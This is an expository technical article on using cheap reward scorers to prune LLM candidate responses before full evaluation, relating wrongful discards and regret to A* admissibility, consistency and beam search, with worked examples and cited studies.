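# When cheap reward scorers discard the response a full evaluator would prefer

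## Filtering candidates with a cheap scorer before a full evaluation

Large language models can write many responses to one prompt, and the responses vary in quality. Many systems therefore generate a batch of candidates, evaluate each one and return the highest-rated one. Careful evaluation takes time and money, so designers often use a quicker, cheaper scorer to rank the batch first, and only the top few candidates get the full evaluation. Sometimes the cheaper scorer discards the response that the full evaluation would have ranked first. This error goes unnoticed because the discarded responses are never fully evaluated.

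CodeMonkeys, a bug-fixing system from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence lab, writes ten candidate edits for each bug, runs tests that the model also wrote, and keeps the three edits that pass the most tests. A longer procedure then writes further tests to choose among those three. An edit ranked fourth never reaches this stage, however good it is. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) includes a similar filter among its baselines. Each new program runs on 20% of the test items, and only programs that reach a top-25% threshold run on the full set. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a softer scheme, which ranks N responses in a first round of comparisons and then uses the remaining comparisons to test responses against the top k. This reduces the number of comparisons from the order of N² to the order of N times k.

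### How models generate and score responses

A language model generates a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, it uses the prompt and the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, draws one according to those probabilities, and appends it. It stops when it draws the token that marks the end. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can yield different responses. The part of a response generated so far is called its prefix.

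A reward model is a second model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, where higher is better. In the usual method, described in the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), people compare pairs of responses, and the reward model is trained to score the preferred one higher. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, puts the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 at 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Because only the difference matters, adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences, as Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. A score of 4 may therefore be excellent for one prompt and poor for another, which makes a single cutoff for all prompts hard to justify.

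An outcome reward model scores a whole response, while a process reward model (PRM) scores the intermediate steps. A value model predicts the average final score, or the chance of success, if generation continues from a given prefix. PRMs and value models can be nearly the same. For example, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats the PRM's score after a step as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the prompt and the steps so far.

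The simplest way to use such scores is best-of-N, in which the system generates N complete responses, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) give 4 to 128 as the practical range for N, and say that matching the best fine-tuning methods of the time might take 1,000 to 60,000. Running that many to completion would need dozens or hundreds of accelerators, so their method stops weak responses early.

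Reward-guided decoding scores text as it is being generated. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the general loop: the language model generates N candidate segments, the reward model selects the top k, and the system appends these to their prefixes, repeating until k responses are complete. A segment can be anything from one token to a whole response. Beam search extends several prefixes in parallel and keeps only the top few after each step. For example, with four prefixes and four continuations of each, it keeps four of the sixteen candidates. The narrowest version, in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025), samples several continuations of a single prefix, appends the highest-scoring one and discards the others.

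### Wrongful discards, survival and regret

The full evaluator, F, makes the final judgement, and the proxy scorer, P, gives a score that takes fewer resources to produce. Depending on the setting, F may be a large reward model that reads the finished response, a strong language model acting as judge, a program that checks answers, or a person. Pruning means dropping a candidate for good, so the system neither continues it nor shows it to F.

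Take four finished responses to one prompt, with both scores on the same ten-point scale:

| Response | F | P | Kept when two survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | no |
| B | 8 | 7 | yes |
| C | 6 | 6 | yes |
| D | 3 | 2 | no |

The budget allows two full evaluations. P ranks the responses B, C, A, D, so the system keeps B and C, and F then picks B. Pruning D did no harm, but pruning A was a wrongful discard because F would have ranked it first. Regret is the F score of the best candidate minus the F score of the one returned, which here is 9 − 8 = 1. This happens even though P orders four of the six pairs correctly. Both of its mistakes involve A.

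Wrongful selection is the opposite error: a system returns a bad candidate because a scorer rated it too high. If P had given D a 10 and the system had returned the candidate P scored highest without running F, the user would have received D, with a regret of 6.

For four fixed responses, A either survives the cut or does not. The survival probability is the fraction of the time that the best candidate survives over many prompts, or over many batches for the same prompt. Keeping m of N candidates at random gives a survival probability of m/N, so a scorer that keeps two of four has to beat one half to be worth running. A filter that often discards the best response can still have low regret if the runner-up is nearly as good.

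Unfinished candidates need one more convention because F scores only complete responses. When a system generates N responses independently and stops some early, the natural comparison uses the response each stopped prefix would have become. In a branching search, a prefix has many possible endings, so the relevant value is the best F score still reachable from it.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each, using reference scores in place of F. Across all responses, the judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, which many teams would accept. Yet the judge's top choice was the best response only 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice. This 31.6% is the survival probability for a filter that keeps one of four responses. The judge captured 21.0%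 of the possible gain over random choice, a measure Landesberg calls "recovery", so its average regret was still 79% of the regret from picking at random.

A filter chooses among responses to one prompt, so evidence about a proxy scorer is relevant to pruning only to the extent that it shows how the scorer ranks those responses. Much of the 0.47 correlation came from agreement about which prompts had good responses overall. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 distinct scores, so two thirds of the pairs that Landesberg compared were ties.

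### Three gaps between a cheap score and a good response

A cheap score can go wrong in three places, and a number about one of them is weak evidence about the others.

The prefix gap is the difference between a reward model's score on a prefix (the partial reward) and its score on the finished response. The partial reward sometimes predicts the final score. Sun and colleagues asked a model how to steal from a bank account and compared two responses. The one that began by refusing had a partial reward of 2.92 and a final score of 8.19, while the one that began to explain had a partial reward of −1.88 and a final score of −0.50. But the partial reward can be a poor predictor, because a response can change direction after the prefix and reward models are normally trained on complete responses. Cutting a response in the middle of a word can by itself lower the score, according to *Controlling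 Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*.

Measurements of the prefix gap vary a lot. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) compared partial and final rewards on 50 prompts and found a correlation of 0.51 after the first block of tokens and 0.97 after the third. The early figure matters more because early pruning saves the most computation, and the correlation has to reach 1 anyway once the prefix is the whole response. Xie and colleagues took pairs of responses from a human preference dataset and checked whether the reward model scored the preferred one higher when it saw only the opening. It did so for 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50, where chance is 50%. They compared against the dataset's preference labels rather than the reward model's own scores on the full text, so some of the shortfall comes from the human gap described below.

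A small scorer and a large one can disagree even when both read the same finished response. Xu and colleagues cite results on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a scorer can detect small changes in content and ignore style. Skywork-Reward, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, chose correctly in 46.6% of cases, which is worse than guessing. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model used as a judge, chose correctly in 78.9%. The two must therefore have disagreed on at least 32% of the cases. The judge takes more compute because it writes out a long chain of reasoning before its verdict, whereas the small model reads the response and outputs a number. Both models are old and the subset is deliberately hard, so the exact difference may not hold for other pairs of scorers.

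The human gap is the difference between the full evaluator's rankings and what people want. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models with recorded human choices, excluding ties. Accuracy ranged from 57% for the public model on coding to 88% for the proprietary model on mathematics, where it still disagreed with people on about one pair in eight.

Experiments on proxy scorers often use another reward model as the evaluator. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), three proxy reward models each selected the response they scored highest from up to 405 per prompt, and a "gold" reward model scored the selections. Of the three, the ordinary Bradley–Terry proxy gave its own selections the highest scores, but the gold model gave those selections the lowest. This is good evidence of a gap between proxy and gold scores, but it doesn't show whether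 people would agree with the gold model, which also only approximates human preference.

"Best aligned" therefore means only that F ranks the response first. A wrongful discard is an error relative to F, so where F is mistaken, the discarded response may not have been worth keeping.

### From lowest cost to highest reward

Computer scientists studied the problem of dropping options based on an estimate long before language models. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced the algorithm A* (pronounced "A-star"). Their running example is a road map, where cities are nodes and the aim is to find the shortest route from a start to a goal. For each node n that the search has reached, g(n) is the length of the best route to it so far, and the heuristic h(n) estimates the distance still to go, for instance by the straight-line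 distance. A* always expands the open node with the lowest sum f(n) = g(n) + h(n), adding that node's neighbours to the list of open nodes. It stops when the node with the lowest sum is a goal.

Text generation can be framed the same way, and *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys a large body of work that does this. A node is a prefix, expanding it means sampling continuations, and a goal is a finished response. *SCPRM* (2026) uses rewards instead of costs and looks for the largest G(n) + H(n), the reward so far plus an estimate of the reward to come. If G = −g and H = −h, the node with the lowest total cost is also the node with the highest total reward.

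Changing the sign to turn costs into rewards also reverses the inequalities. The airline distance never exceeds the road distance, so it never overestimates the cost. The corresponding reward estimate never underestimates the reward, a property called admissibility. An outcome reward model gives no reward until the response is complete, so G is zero for every prefix and the sum reduces to H, an estimate of the best final score still reachable.

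Reward scores lack some of the structure that made the older search problems tractable. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) explains that when the aim is to find the most probable text, each token adds its negative log-probability to a running total, so the total so far is exact and never shrinks. *Best-First Beam Search* (2020) uses the equivalent fact that a prefix's log-probability never rises as the text grows. A partial reward can rise or fall. In Sun and colleagues' example, the refusal's reward rose from 2.92 to 8.19.

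*A\*-Decoding* (Chatziveroglou, 2025) borrows the formula of A\* search, f = g + h, without the structure that A\*'s guarantee depends on. It takes a PRM score r between 0 and 1 and sets h = 1 − r, so a better prefix has a lower h. When a step improves the score, the cost so far, g, grows by the amount that h falls, and f stays the same. When a step worsens the score, g stays the same and f rises by the drop in r. So f equals its starting value plus every fall in the PRM score along the way, and the search prefers prefixes whose score has fallen least in total. That may be a sensible preference, and the method did well on mathematics problems. But Chatziveroglou describes h as a measure of local quality, not of distance to the goal, and the guarantee that Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved for A\* requires an h that never overestimates that distance.

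### Ordering the work and discarding candidates

A* uses its heuristic to choose which node to expand next. A node with a poor estimate stays on the open list, and the search returns to it if the nodes ranked above it turn out badly. Beam search uses the same kind of estimate to decide which nodes to delete. *Beam-Stack Search* (Zhou and Hansen, 2005) describes the standard version, which expands the w most promising nodes at each level and permanently removes the rest. The search is greedy when w = 1 and complete when w has no limit. For values in between, it can lose the best solution, or every solution.

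Zhou and Hansen distinguish pruning by bounds, where the algorithm can prove that a node cannot lead to a better solution than one it already has, from pruning because memory is full, where it has no such proof. Their algorithm also prunes when memory runs out, but it records what it removed and returns to it later, so a bad cut slows the search but doesn't lose the answer. Chatziveroglou's decoder orders open prefixes by f, but it also caps the number of prefixes at each depth. It fills those places in order of arrival and discards later arrivals regardless of score.

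Ordering responses by P can still discard A if evaluation stops early. When P only sets the order of work, F scores B, C, A and D in turn, so A's low P score does no harm. If the budget runs out after two evaluations, F never scores A. Stopping early without that risk requires some assurance that no unscored response can beat the best one found so far, and a ranking by P alone does not provide it.

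## Admissible scorers: upper bounds that make discarding safe

In *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, Hart, Nilsson and Raphael call an algorithm "admissible" if it always finds a lowest-cost path to a goal, on any graph where every step costs at least some fixed positive amount. Their first theorem is that A\* is admissible if its heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost. Later writers, including Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) in *LeanPlan*, apply the word to the heuristic itself if it meets this condition in every state.

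Suppose, for contradiction, that A\* stops at a goal by a path of cost 12 when a path of cost 10 exists. Some node on the cost-10 path is then still on the open list, and A\* has already found the lowest-cost path to it. The heuristic doesn't overestimate the remaining cost, so the node's f is at most 10. A\* always expands the node with the lowest f, so it would have expanded this one before accepting a goal at 12.

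### The same argument for rewards

Let M(y) be the highest F score of any finished response that starts with the prefix y. If y is finished, M(y) is F(y). A scorer U is admissible if U(y) ≥ M(y) for every y.

Now suppose F has scored a finished response z and given it b, and suppose U(y) < b. For any finished response w that starts with y,

F(w) ≤ M(y) ≤ U(y) < b = F(z).

Every ending of y therefore scores below z, so discarding y cannot lose the best response. The system keeps z as its incumbent until F scores another response higher, so b can only rise and a safe discard stays safe. If U(y) equals b, discarding y may lose a response that ties with z, but not one that beats it. A system that always works on the candidate with the highest U can stop once b is at least as high as every remaining U, which is A\*'s stopping rule with the signs reversed.

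The proof uses a bound on y and a full score for z. It makes no use of how well U ranks the candidates, and U can in fact rank them terribly. Here are the four responses from the earlier example again, with an admissible scorer added:

| Response | F | P | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 9.2 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 8.5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 9.5 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 9.8 |

U orders only one of the six pairs correctly, while P orders four correctly. A system that follows U runs F on D, C and A, then drops B because its bound of 8.5 is below A's score of 9. It returns A, the right answer, after three evaluations instead of four. A system that treated P as a bound would evaluate B first and then discard the other three, including A, because their P scores are all below B's score of 8.

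The proof does not cover keeping a fixed top k, even when the scorer is admissible. The top two responses by U are D and C, so a system that keeps two discards A. C's bound of 9.5 shows only that C might be better than A. To discard A safely, the system needs a response that F has scored above 9.2, and none exists.

High correlation between two sets of scores doesn't help either, because it describes a trend across many candidates, while the proof needs an inequality for one candidate, which may be an exception. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) offers a probabilistic guarantee instead. The risk of pruning the best response falls exponentially with Δ²/σ², where Δ is that response's lead in expected partial reward over its nearest rival and σ measures the noise. According to the paper, a high correlation doesn't necessarily imply a large Δ.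 The derivation also assumes that Δ is positive, so the best response must already have the highest expected partial reward when candidates are pruned.

### Why a perfect value model is inadmissible

A value model predicts the average score over a prefix's possible endings. An average cannot exceed a maximum, so even a perfect value model scores every prefix at or below M(y), and the two are equal only when all the endings score the same. An admissible scorer may err only by scoring a prefix above M(y).

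Say prefix X ends at 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise at 0, while prefix Y always ends at 4. The perfect value model gives X a 1 and Y a 4, and a system that keeps one prefix keeps Y. If the system can afford k continuations of X and returns the best, its expected score is 10 × (1 − 0.9^k):

| Continuations | All from X | All from Y | One from Y, the rest from X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
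| 2 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |

The value model is right if there will be only one continuation. With five or more, X alone beats Y. The last column shows a bigger problem for pruning, because with a budget of two, keeping both prefixes is already better than keeping either one. Once the system has a response that scores 4, another continuation of Y adds nothing, while a continuation of X adds 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 on average.

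So the right score for a prefix depends on how many continuations remain and on the best result so far. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem for an agent that makes several attempts and keeps only the best result. In their example, the agent has two attempts and two actions: a safe one that gives a reward of 1/2 with probability 1 − γ, and a risky one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4. With γ = 0.1, the best plan fixed in advance uses each action once and has an expected best reward of 0.5875. The expected best reward rises to 0.6075 if the agent tries the safe action first, then switches to the risky action if the first attempt succeeded and repeats the safe action if it failed. They prove that in some problems this kind of adaptation improves the expected best result by about 24% when the number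 of attempts is large.

Poiani and colleagues also show that, at a given point in a given attempt, the agent needs only the current state, the best return so far and the reward collected in the current attempt, rather than its whole history. An ordinary value model's only inputs are the prompt and the prefix, so training cannot make its score depend on the incumbent or the number of attempts left.

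Accounting for compute adds another term. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) compares each possible continuation to a box with an unknown prize and a price for opening it. A box is worth opening only if the expected improvement over the best reward so far exceeds the price. This calculation requires the distribution of rewards behind each continuation, which is much more information than one number per prefix.

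Another option is to train the scorer on maxima. *MaxCode* (2026) does this for programs that an AI system is trying to speed up. Its value function takes the current program and the best reward so far, and predicts the highest discounted reward later in the search. The paper motivates this with two functions that both earn zero, one that does nothing and one that has all the necessary logic but a small syntax error. The second has better prospects, which the current reward doesn't show. A maximum is a better target for pruning than an average, but the predictions are still not upper bounds, because the highest reward a past search reached may be below the highest available, and the network can also underpredict its target.

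An admissible score corresponds to sampling an unlimited number of continuations. As k grows, the expected best from X approaches M(X) = 10. For a system that can sample only three continuations, a score of 10 is safe but far too high, and the system would keep X in many cases where dropping it would lose almost nothing.

### Exact decoding with probability bounds

A text's log-probability never rises as tokens are added, so a prefix's log-probability is an upper bound on the log-probability of every response that starts with that prefix.

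Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used this bound to find the single most probable translation under a neural translation model. There are too many possible translations to list, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 sequences of 20 tokens. Their search takes the output of beam search as its first incumbent and explores continuations depth-first. It abandons any prefix whose log-probability falls below the incumbent's, and replaces the incumbent whenever it finds a better complete translation. At each step it tries the end-of-sentence token first, which often produces a stronger incumbent early and so allows more pruning.

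They ran the search on 2,169 English sentences for translation into German. Beam search with ten prefixes had missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences. Using 100 prefixes took ten times as long and only reduced the misses to 53.6%. If log-probability is F, every miss is a wrongful discard by a fixed cut.

The exact search also showed that log-probability was a bad F. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. On BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, exact search scored 2.1 and beam search with ten prefixes scored 30.3. Beam search did better because it wrongfully discarded many of the most probable translations. Empty responses can also be the most probable ones in larger models. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) applied this search to LLaMA language models with 7 billion parameters, and in *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) the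 most probable response from the base LLaMA model was empty for 70.7% of prompts.

A common remedy is to divide the log-probability by the length of the response, but this breaks the bound because a longer response can score higher than its own prefix. Stahlberg and Byrne made the search exact again by keeping a separate threshold for each length. The empty translations disappeared, and exact search scored 36.4 BLEU on the subset of sentences they tested, about the same as beam search under the same normalised score (36.3).

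*Entropy-informed Decoding* (Evans, Ganesh and Ardon, 2026) uses a simpler bound for a similar score, the log-probability divided by a power of the length. The decoder first generates one response greedily as the incumbent. For each unfinished prefix, it then calculates the score the response would get if every remaining token had probability 1 and the response ran to the maximum length. No completion of the prefix can score higher, so the decoder can safely drop the prefix if this bound is below the incumbent's score. But the decoder also tries only a limited number of next tokens and keeps only a fixed number of prefixes after each round, and either limit can exclude the best response.

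Pruning with a bound can use a fixed threshold instead of an incumbent. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) describes a depth-first search for ARC, a collection of visual puzzles, that drops a prefix as soon as its probability falls below a fixed threshold. The search cannot lose an answer that is above the threshold and within the length limit. But it never finds a correct answer below the threshold, and a designer has to set the threshold before knowing how probable the correct answer is.

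These bounds apply to probability and don't carry over to reward. *Spend Search Where It Pays* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, points out that one item can be more probable than another yet have a lower reward. Pruning by probability can then remove every path to the best item.

### Bounds from counting what remains

The strongest guarantees come from planning. A planning task gives a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, and an optimal planner finds the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Pereira and colleagues had an AI coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, write heuristics for whole families of tasks and proofs that the heuristics never overestimate. Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs, checks each proof mechanically, so nobody has to trust the agent's own report of success.

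One family concerns a lift that carries passengers between floors. Each waiting passenger has to board and leave, which takes two actions, and each passenger on board has to leave, which takes one. The lift also has to visit every floor where somebody is waiting or wants to get off, apart from its current floor, and each visit takes at least one move. With three passengers waiting, one on board and four floors to visit, the heuristic gives 2 × 3 + 1 + 4 = 11. No single action reduces this count by more than one, so no plan can take fewer than 11 actions. The formal proof likewise shows that the estimate is zero at every goal and can fall only by a limited amount in one step.

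Testing cannot replace the proof, because admissibility has to hold in every state of every task in the family, including tasks much larger than any example. Some of the test tasks had 57 times as many objects as the largest training task. The agent produced a heuristic and a valid proof for all 13 families, taking an average of 70 minutes and $17.30 per family. With these heuristics the planner solved 348 of 1,170 test tasks, while Scorpion, the leading optimal planner, solved 272, though Scorpion solved more in five of the families. So requiring admissibility didn't limit the agent to weak heuristics.

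The proofs depend on assumptions about the tasks, such as that at most one block sits directly on top of another. The planner checks these assumptions before it starts and rejects any task that violates them, which happened three times. The guarantee also covers only the formal description of the task, so if that description doesn't match the real lift, an "optimal" plan may not be the best one in practice.

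These bounds work because the rules are written down and every plan must include certain actions. Some full evaluators have a similar structure. Suppose F is the number of tests that a program passes out of 100, and the incumbent passes 90. A program that has failed 11 tests can finish with at most 89, so the system can safely stop testing it. The filter described earlier, which first runs each new program on 20% of the test items, can discard a program that would have beaten the incumbent. A program that passes 12 of its first 20 tests may well miss the filter's threshold, yet it can still finish with 92.

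### Learned heuristics that rarely overestimate

In *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) train neural networks to be admissible almost everywhere. They work with Rubik's Cube, where search programs often rely on a pattern database, which is a table of exact distances for a simplified puzzle, such as one where only the corner pieces matter. Solving the simplified puzzle never takes more moves than solving the full one, so the table is admissible. The corner table has 88 million entries. Programmers usually shrink such tables by grouping entries and storing the smallest distance in each group, which keeps the estimates admissible but weakens them. Futuhi and Sturtevant instead train a small network to reproduce the table.

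The network assigns a probability to each possible distance. Ordinary cross-entropy training rewards probability on the true distance d and treats a guess that is one too high just like a guess that is one too low. Their loss function, called Cross-Entropy Admissibility, gives credit for probability on any distance k up to d, weighted by (k/d)^β, and no credit above d:

loss = −log Σ (k/d)^β p(k) − η log p(d), with the sum over k from 1 to d.

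The weight favours distances close to d, because an estimate far below the true distance is safe but gives the search little guidance. A smaller β puts more emphasis on admissibility. The second term, with a small η, pulls the network toward the exact answer.

Across four tables, networks trained with the ordinary loss overestimated between 0.2% and 15% of states. With the new loss, the rate ranged from 3 in 10 million to 9 in 100,000. The corner network had the lowest rate, equivalent to about 26 of the 88 million states. Its average estimate was 8.76, the same as in the full table, while a compressed table about the same size as the network averaged 6.84. A search using the network generated fewer than half as many nodes as one using the compressed table.

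Two theorems bound the effect of the remaining errors. If A\* may revisit nodes, its solution exceeds the optimum by at most the largest overestimate along an optimal path. The second theorem bounds the average of this largest overestimate over new starting positions. With probability 1 − δ, it is at most the average over N training positions plus a term that shrinks like √((n + log(1/δ))/N), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of states. The full cube has 4.33 × 10¹⁹ states, so this bound is too loose to be informative at any realistic N. Other results in the paper depend on the size of the simplified puzzle or of the network rather than on n.

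A proof of admissibility covers every state, whereas the statistical result holds on average over starting positions drawn from the same distribution as the training data, so any single search can still return a worse path. Pereira and colleagues draw this contrast with their own work.

The difference matters more for pruning than one would expect from the tiny error rates. Overestimating a cost corresponds to underestimating a reward, so the equivalent error rate for a reward scorer is the share of candidates it rates too low. Underrating a poor candidate is harmless, but if the scorer underrates the best one, the system may discard it. The overall rate doesn't show which candidates are affected, and the best one may be especially at risk, because the best response to a prompt is often unusual and learned scorers tend to pull unusual cases toward the average. Futuhi and Sturtevant could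 count their errors because the table holds the exact distance for every state, but no such table exists for text.

### Why useful bounds on a reward model are hard to find

One admissible scorer is always available when F has a fixed scale. If F runs from 0 to 10, a scorer that gives every prefix a 10 never underestimates, but it also never falls below an incumbent's score, so it prunes nothing. The equivalent on a road map is h = 0, which allows for the goal being just beyond any node. As Hart, Nilsson and Raphael note, A\* still works with h = 0, because it can order nodes by the distance travelled so far. An outcome reward model provides no partial reward to order prefixes by, so a constant 10 leaves them all tied. A Bradley–Terry reward model has no natural top score to use as the constant.

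A tighter bound b is valid only if no ending of y scores above b. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the closely related problem of deciding whether any text reaches a given score on a transformer that reads text and outputs a number. No algorithm can decide this for every transformer in the general class the paper considers. Limiting the length of the text makes the problem decidable, but it is still NP-complete or harder, depending on how the limit is encoded. These are worst-case results, so the problem could be easier for a particular reward model, and they don't rule out methods that produce valid but loose bounds.

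An assumption about smoothness can give a loose bound. *Tree Reward-Aligned Search for TReASURe in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) assumes that changing one token changes the reward by at most a constant β. Masked diffusion models fill in masked positions in a text, and the method scores a partly masked candidate by filling every gap with a likely token and running the reward model once. Under the assumption, this score is close to the expected reward when the language model is confident about the masked tokens. The paper's theorem bounds the error in estimating an average, so it gives no upper bound on M(y).

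The same assumption does give an upper bound, which is the score of one completed text plus β times the number of tokens still open. But β has to be large, because a single "not" or wrong digit can turn a good answer into a bad one. If one token can move the reward by 2 points and 200 tokens are open, the bound is 400 points above the score of the completed text, which is too high to rule anything out.

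Even an exact M(y) would probably prune very little. A response that starts badly can correct the mistake and start again. With enough room left, its best possible ending may score nearly as high as the best response overall, so M(y) would be almost the same for every prefix. If a system instead generates responses independently, each prefix has only one ending, and M(y) is that ending's score. But without some guarantee about the scorer's error, the only certain way to learn that score is to finish the response and run F, which is the computation that pruning is supposed to avoid.

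## Consistent scorers: how an estimate may change as a response grows

Admissibility is a condition on each estimate separately. Consistency is a stricter condition that compares the estimates at neighbouring nodes. If a step from n to n′ costs c(n, n′), a heuristic is consistent when

h(n) ≤ c(n, n′) + h(n′).

The estimated distance to the goal must therefore not fall by more than the distance just travelled. Straight-line distance meets this condition. If one city is 100 km from the goal in a straight line, another city 30 km away by road must be at least 70 km from the goal.

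*A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* gives an example that breaks the rule. It numbers cities in order of discovery and estimates the remaining distance as the airline distance for odd-numbered cities and as 1 for even-numbered ones. The estimate at the start is 8, which rules out any shorter route, but a city six units from the start has an estimate of 1, which would allow a route of 7. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael expect this kind of conflict when the estimate depends on something unrelated to the state, such as a random number, or when the program computes it more carefully at some nodes than at others.

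### The condition for reward scores

When F scores only finished responses, the steps before the end earn nothing and the step cost drops out. With the sign reversed, a scorer U is consistent if it meets two conditions:

- U(ya) ≤ U(y) for every prefix y and every next token a;
- U(z) ≥ F(z) for every finished response z.

The bound never rises as the text grows, and it is at least the true score once the text is complete. In route-finding on a road map, the second condition corresponds to the heuristic being zero at the goal.

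Every consistent scorer is admissible. The proof is by induction on the number of tokens that a response can still gain before it reaches the length limit. If y is finished, M(y) = F(y) ≤ U(y). Now suppose U ≥ M holds for every prefix with at most k tokens left, and let y have k + 1 left. The best ending of y begins with some token a, so

M(y) = M(ya) ≤ U(ya) ≤ U(y).

The converse is false, because an admissible scorer can be inconsistent. Suppose a prefix has only one possible ending, which F scores at 5, and the scorer's bounds are 6, then 9, then 5 as the response grows. None of these bounds is below 5, so the scorer is admissible, but the rise from 6 to 9 makes it inconsistent.

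The scorer can easily remove that rise by keeping the 6 and ignoring the 9, because the bound of 6 already covered every ending of the shorter prefix, including all the endings of the longer one. Taking the lowest bound so far is the reward version of a technique called pathmax. Pathmax doesn't guarantee consistency on a road map, because a second route to the same city may pass through nodes with different estimates. *Inconsistent heuristics in theory and practice* (Felner, Zahavi and colleagues, 2011) gives an example of this failure. A text prefix has only one route from the prompt, so the running minimum makes any admissible reward scorer consistent.

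A running minimum does not fix a scorer that was already inadmissible. In Sun and colleagues' example, it would hold the refusal's score at 2.92, below its final reward of 8.19. The score would then meet the first condition but violate the second.

### Reopened nodes in A\*

Felner and colleagues illustrate the classical drawback of inconsistency with four nodes. A road of length 1 leads from the start to b, and a road of length 3 leads from the start to c. Another road of length 1 joins b to c, and c is 5 from the goal. The estimates are h(b) = 6 and h(c) = 1, and neither exceeds the true distance to the goal. But the estimate falls by 5 between b and c, which are only 1 apart, so the heuristic is inconsistent.

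A\* computes f(b) = 7 and f(c) = 4, so it expands c first and finds a route to the goal of length 8. Since f(b) is less than 8, A\* expands b next and finds that c is only 2 from the start. It then has to reopen c and expand it a second time to find the best route, which has length 7.

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that this cannot happen with a consistent heuristic. Suppose A\* is about to expand c after reaching it by a route longer than the shortest one. Some node m on the shortest route to c is still open, and A\* already knows the shortest distance to m. By consistency, h(m) is at most the distance from m to c plus h(c), so f(m) is at most the shortest distance to c plus h(c). That is less than A\*'s current value of f(c), so A\* would have expanded m first.

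Martelli constructed a family of graphs in which A\* expands nodes repeatedly, and each extra node roughly doubles the number of expansions. One node has such a high estimate that A\* explores nearly everything else first, then finds a shorter route through that node to all the others. In the six-node version, A\* makes 16 expansions before it reaches the goal, including one node eight times.

This result gave inconsistent heuristics a bad reputation, which Felner and colleagues argue is undeserved. They proved that the number of expansions can grow exponentially only if path costs and estimates do too. If every step costs a whole number no larger than m, A\* makes at most N + N × m × (N − 1) expansions, where N is the number of different nodes it expands. With 20 nodes and steps of cost 1, the limit is 400, whereas 2²⁰ is about a million.

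They also found that inconsistency can speed up a search. On Rubik's Cube, a table of distances for the pieces of one face also works for the other five, by symmetry. Taking the highest value across all six faces gives the best estimate but takes six lookups. Choosing one face at random takes one lookup, and the resulting estimates are often inconsistent. Varying the face helps the search leave regions where using the same face every time would give uninformatively low values. A high estimate can also improve the estimates for neighbouring positions. If one position is at least 5 moves from the solution, a position one move away is at least 4 moves from the solution.

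Little of this carries over to text. The neighbour trick needs reversible moves, but a decoder that only appends tokens cannot get from one continuation to its sibling, so a low bound on one does not limit the other. The scorer can use continuations to lower the bound on y itself only if every possible next token has a low bound. Each prefix has only one route from the prompt, so a search over text never finds a shorter one and never has to reopen a prefix.

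### Late rises in beam search

Beam search cannot reopen a prefix that it has dropped. Here are partial rewards for three responses, with a beam that keeps two:

| Response | After step 1 | After step 2 | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The search drops A after the first step, so it never computes the 5 or the 9, and it returns B with a regret of 2. An admissible but inconsistent estimate makes A\* slower, whereas a score that rises late can make beam search discard the best response.

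A consistent scorer's estimate never rises as a response grows, but beam search can still discard the best response. Suppose the upper bounds for A are 9.2, 9.1 and 9, those for B are 9.8, 8 and 7, and those for C are 9.5, 6 and 4. The search drops A, which ends with the highest bound, because B and C have higher bounds after the first step. The log-probability of a partial translation is a consistent scorer for the log-probability of the full translation, yet beam search missed the most probable translation for more than half of the sentences Stahlberg and Byrne tested.

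Bounds do allow a check afterwards. If the system records the highest bound among the prefixes it dropped, and F scores the returned response at least that high, then none of those prefixes could have led to a better response. Here F gives B a 7 and the highest dropped bound was 9.2, so the check fails. A method that had stored A could then go back to it.

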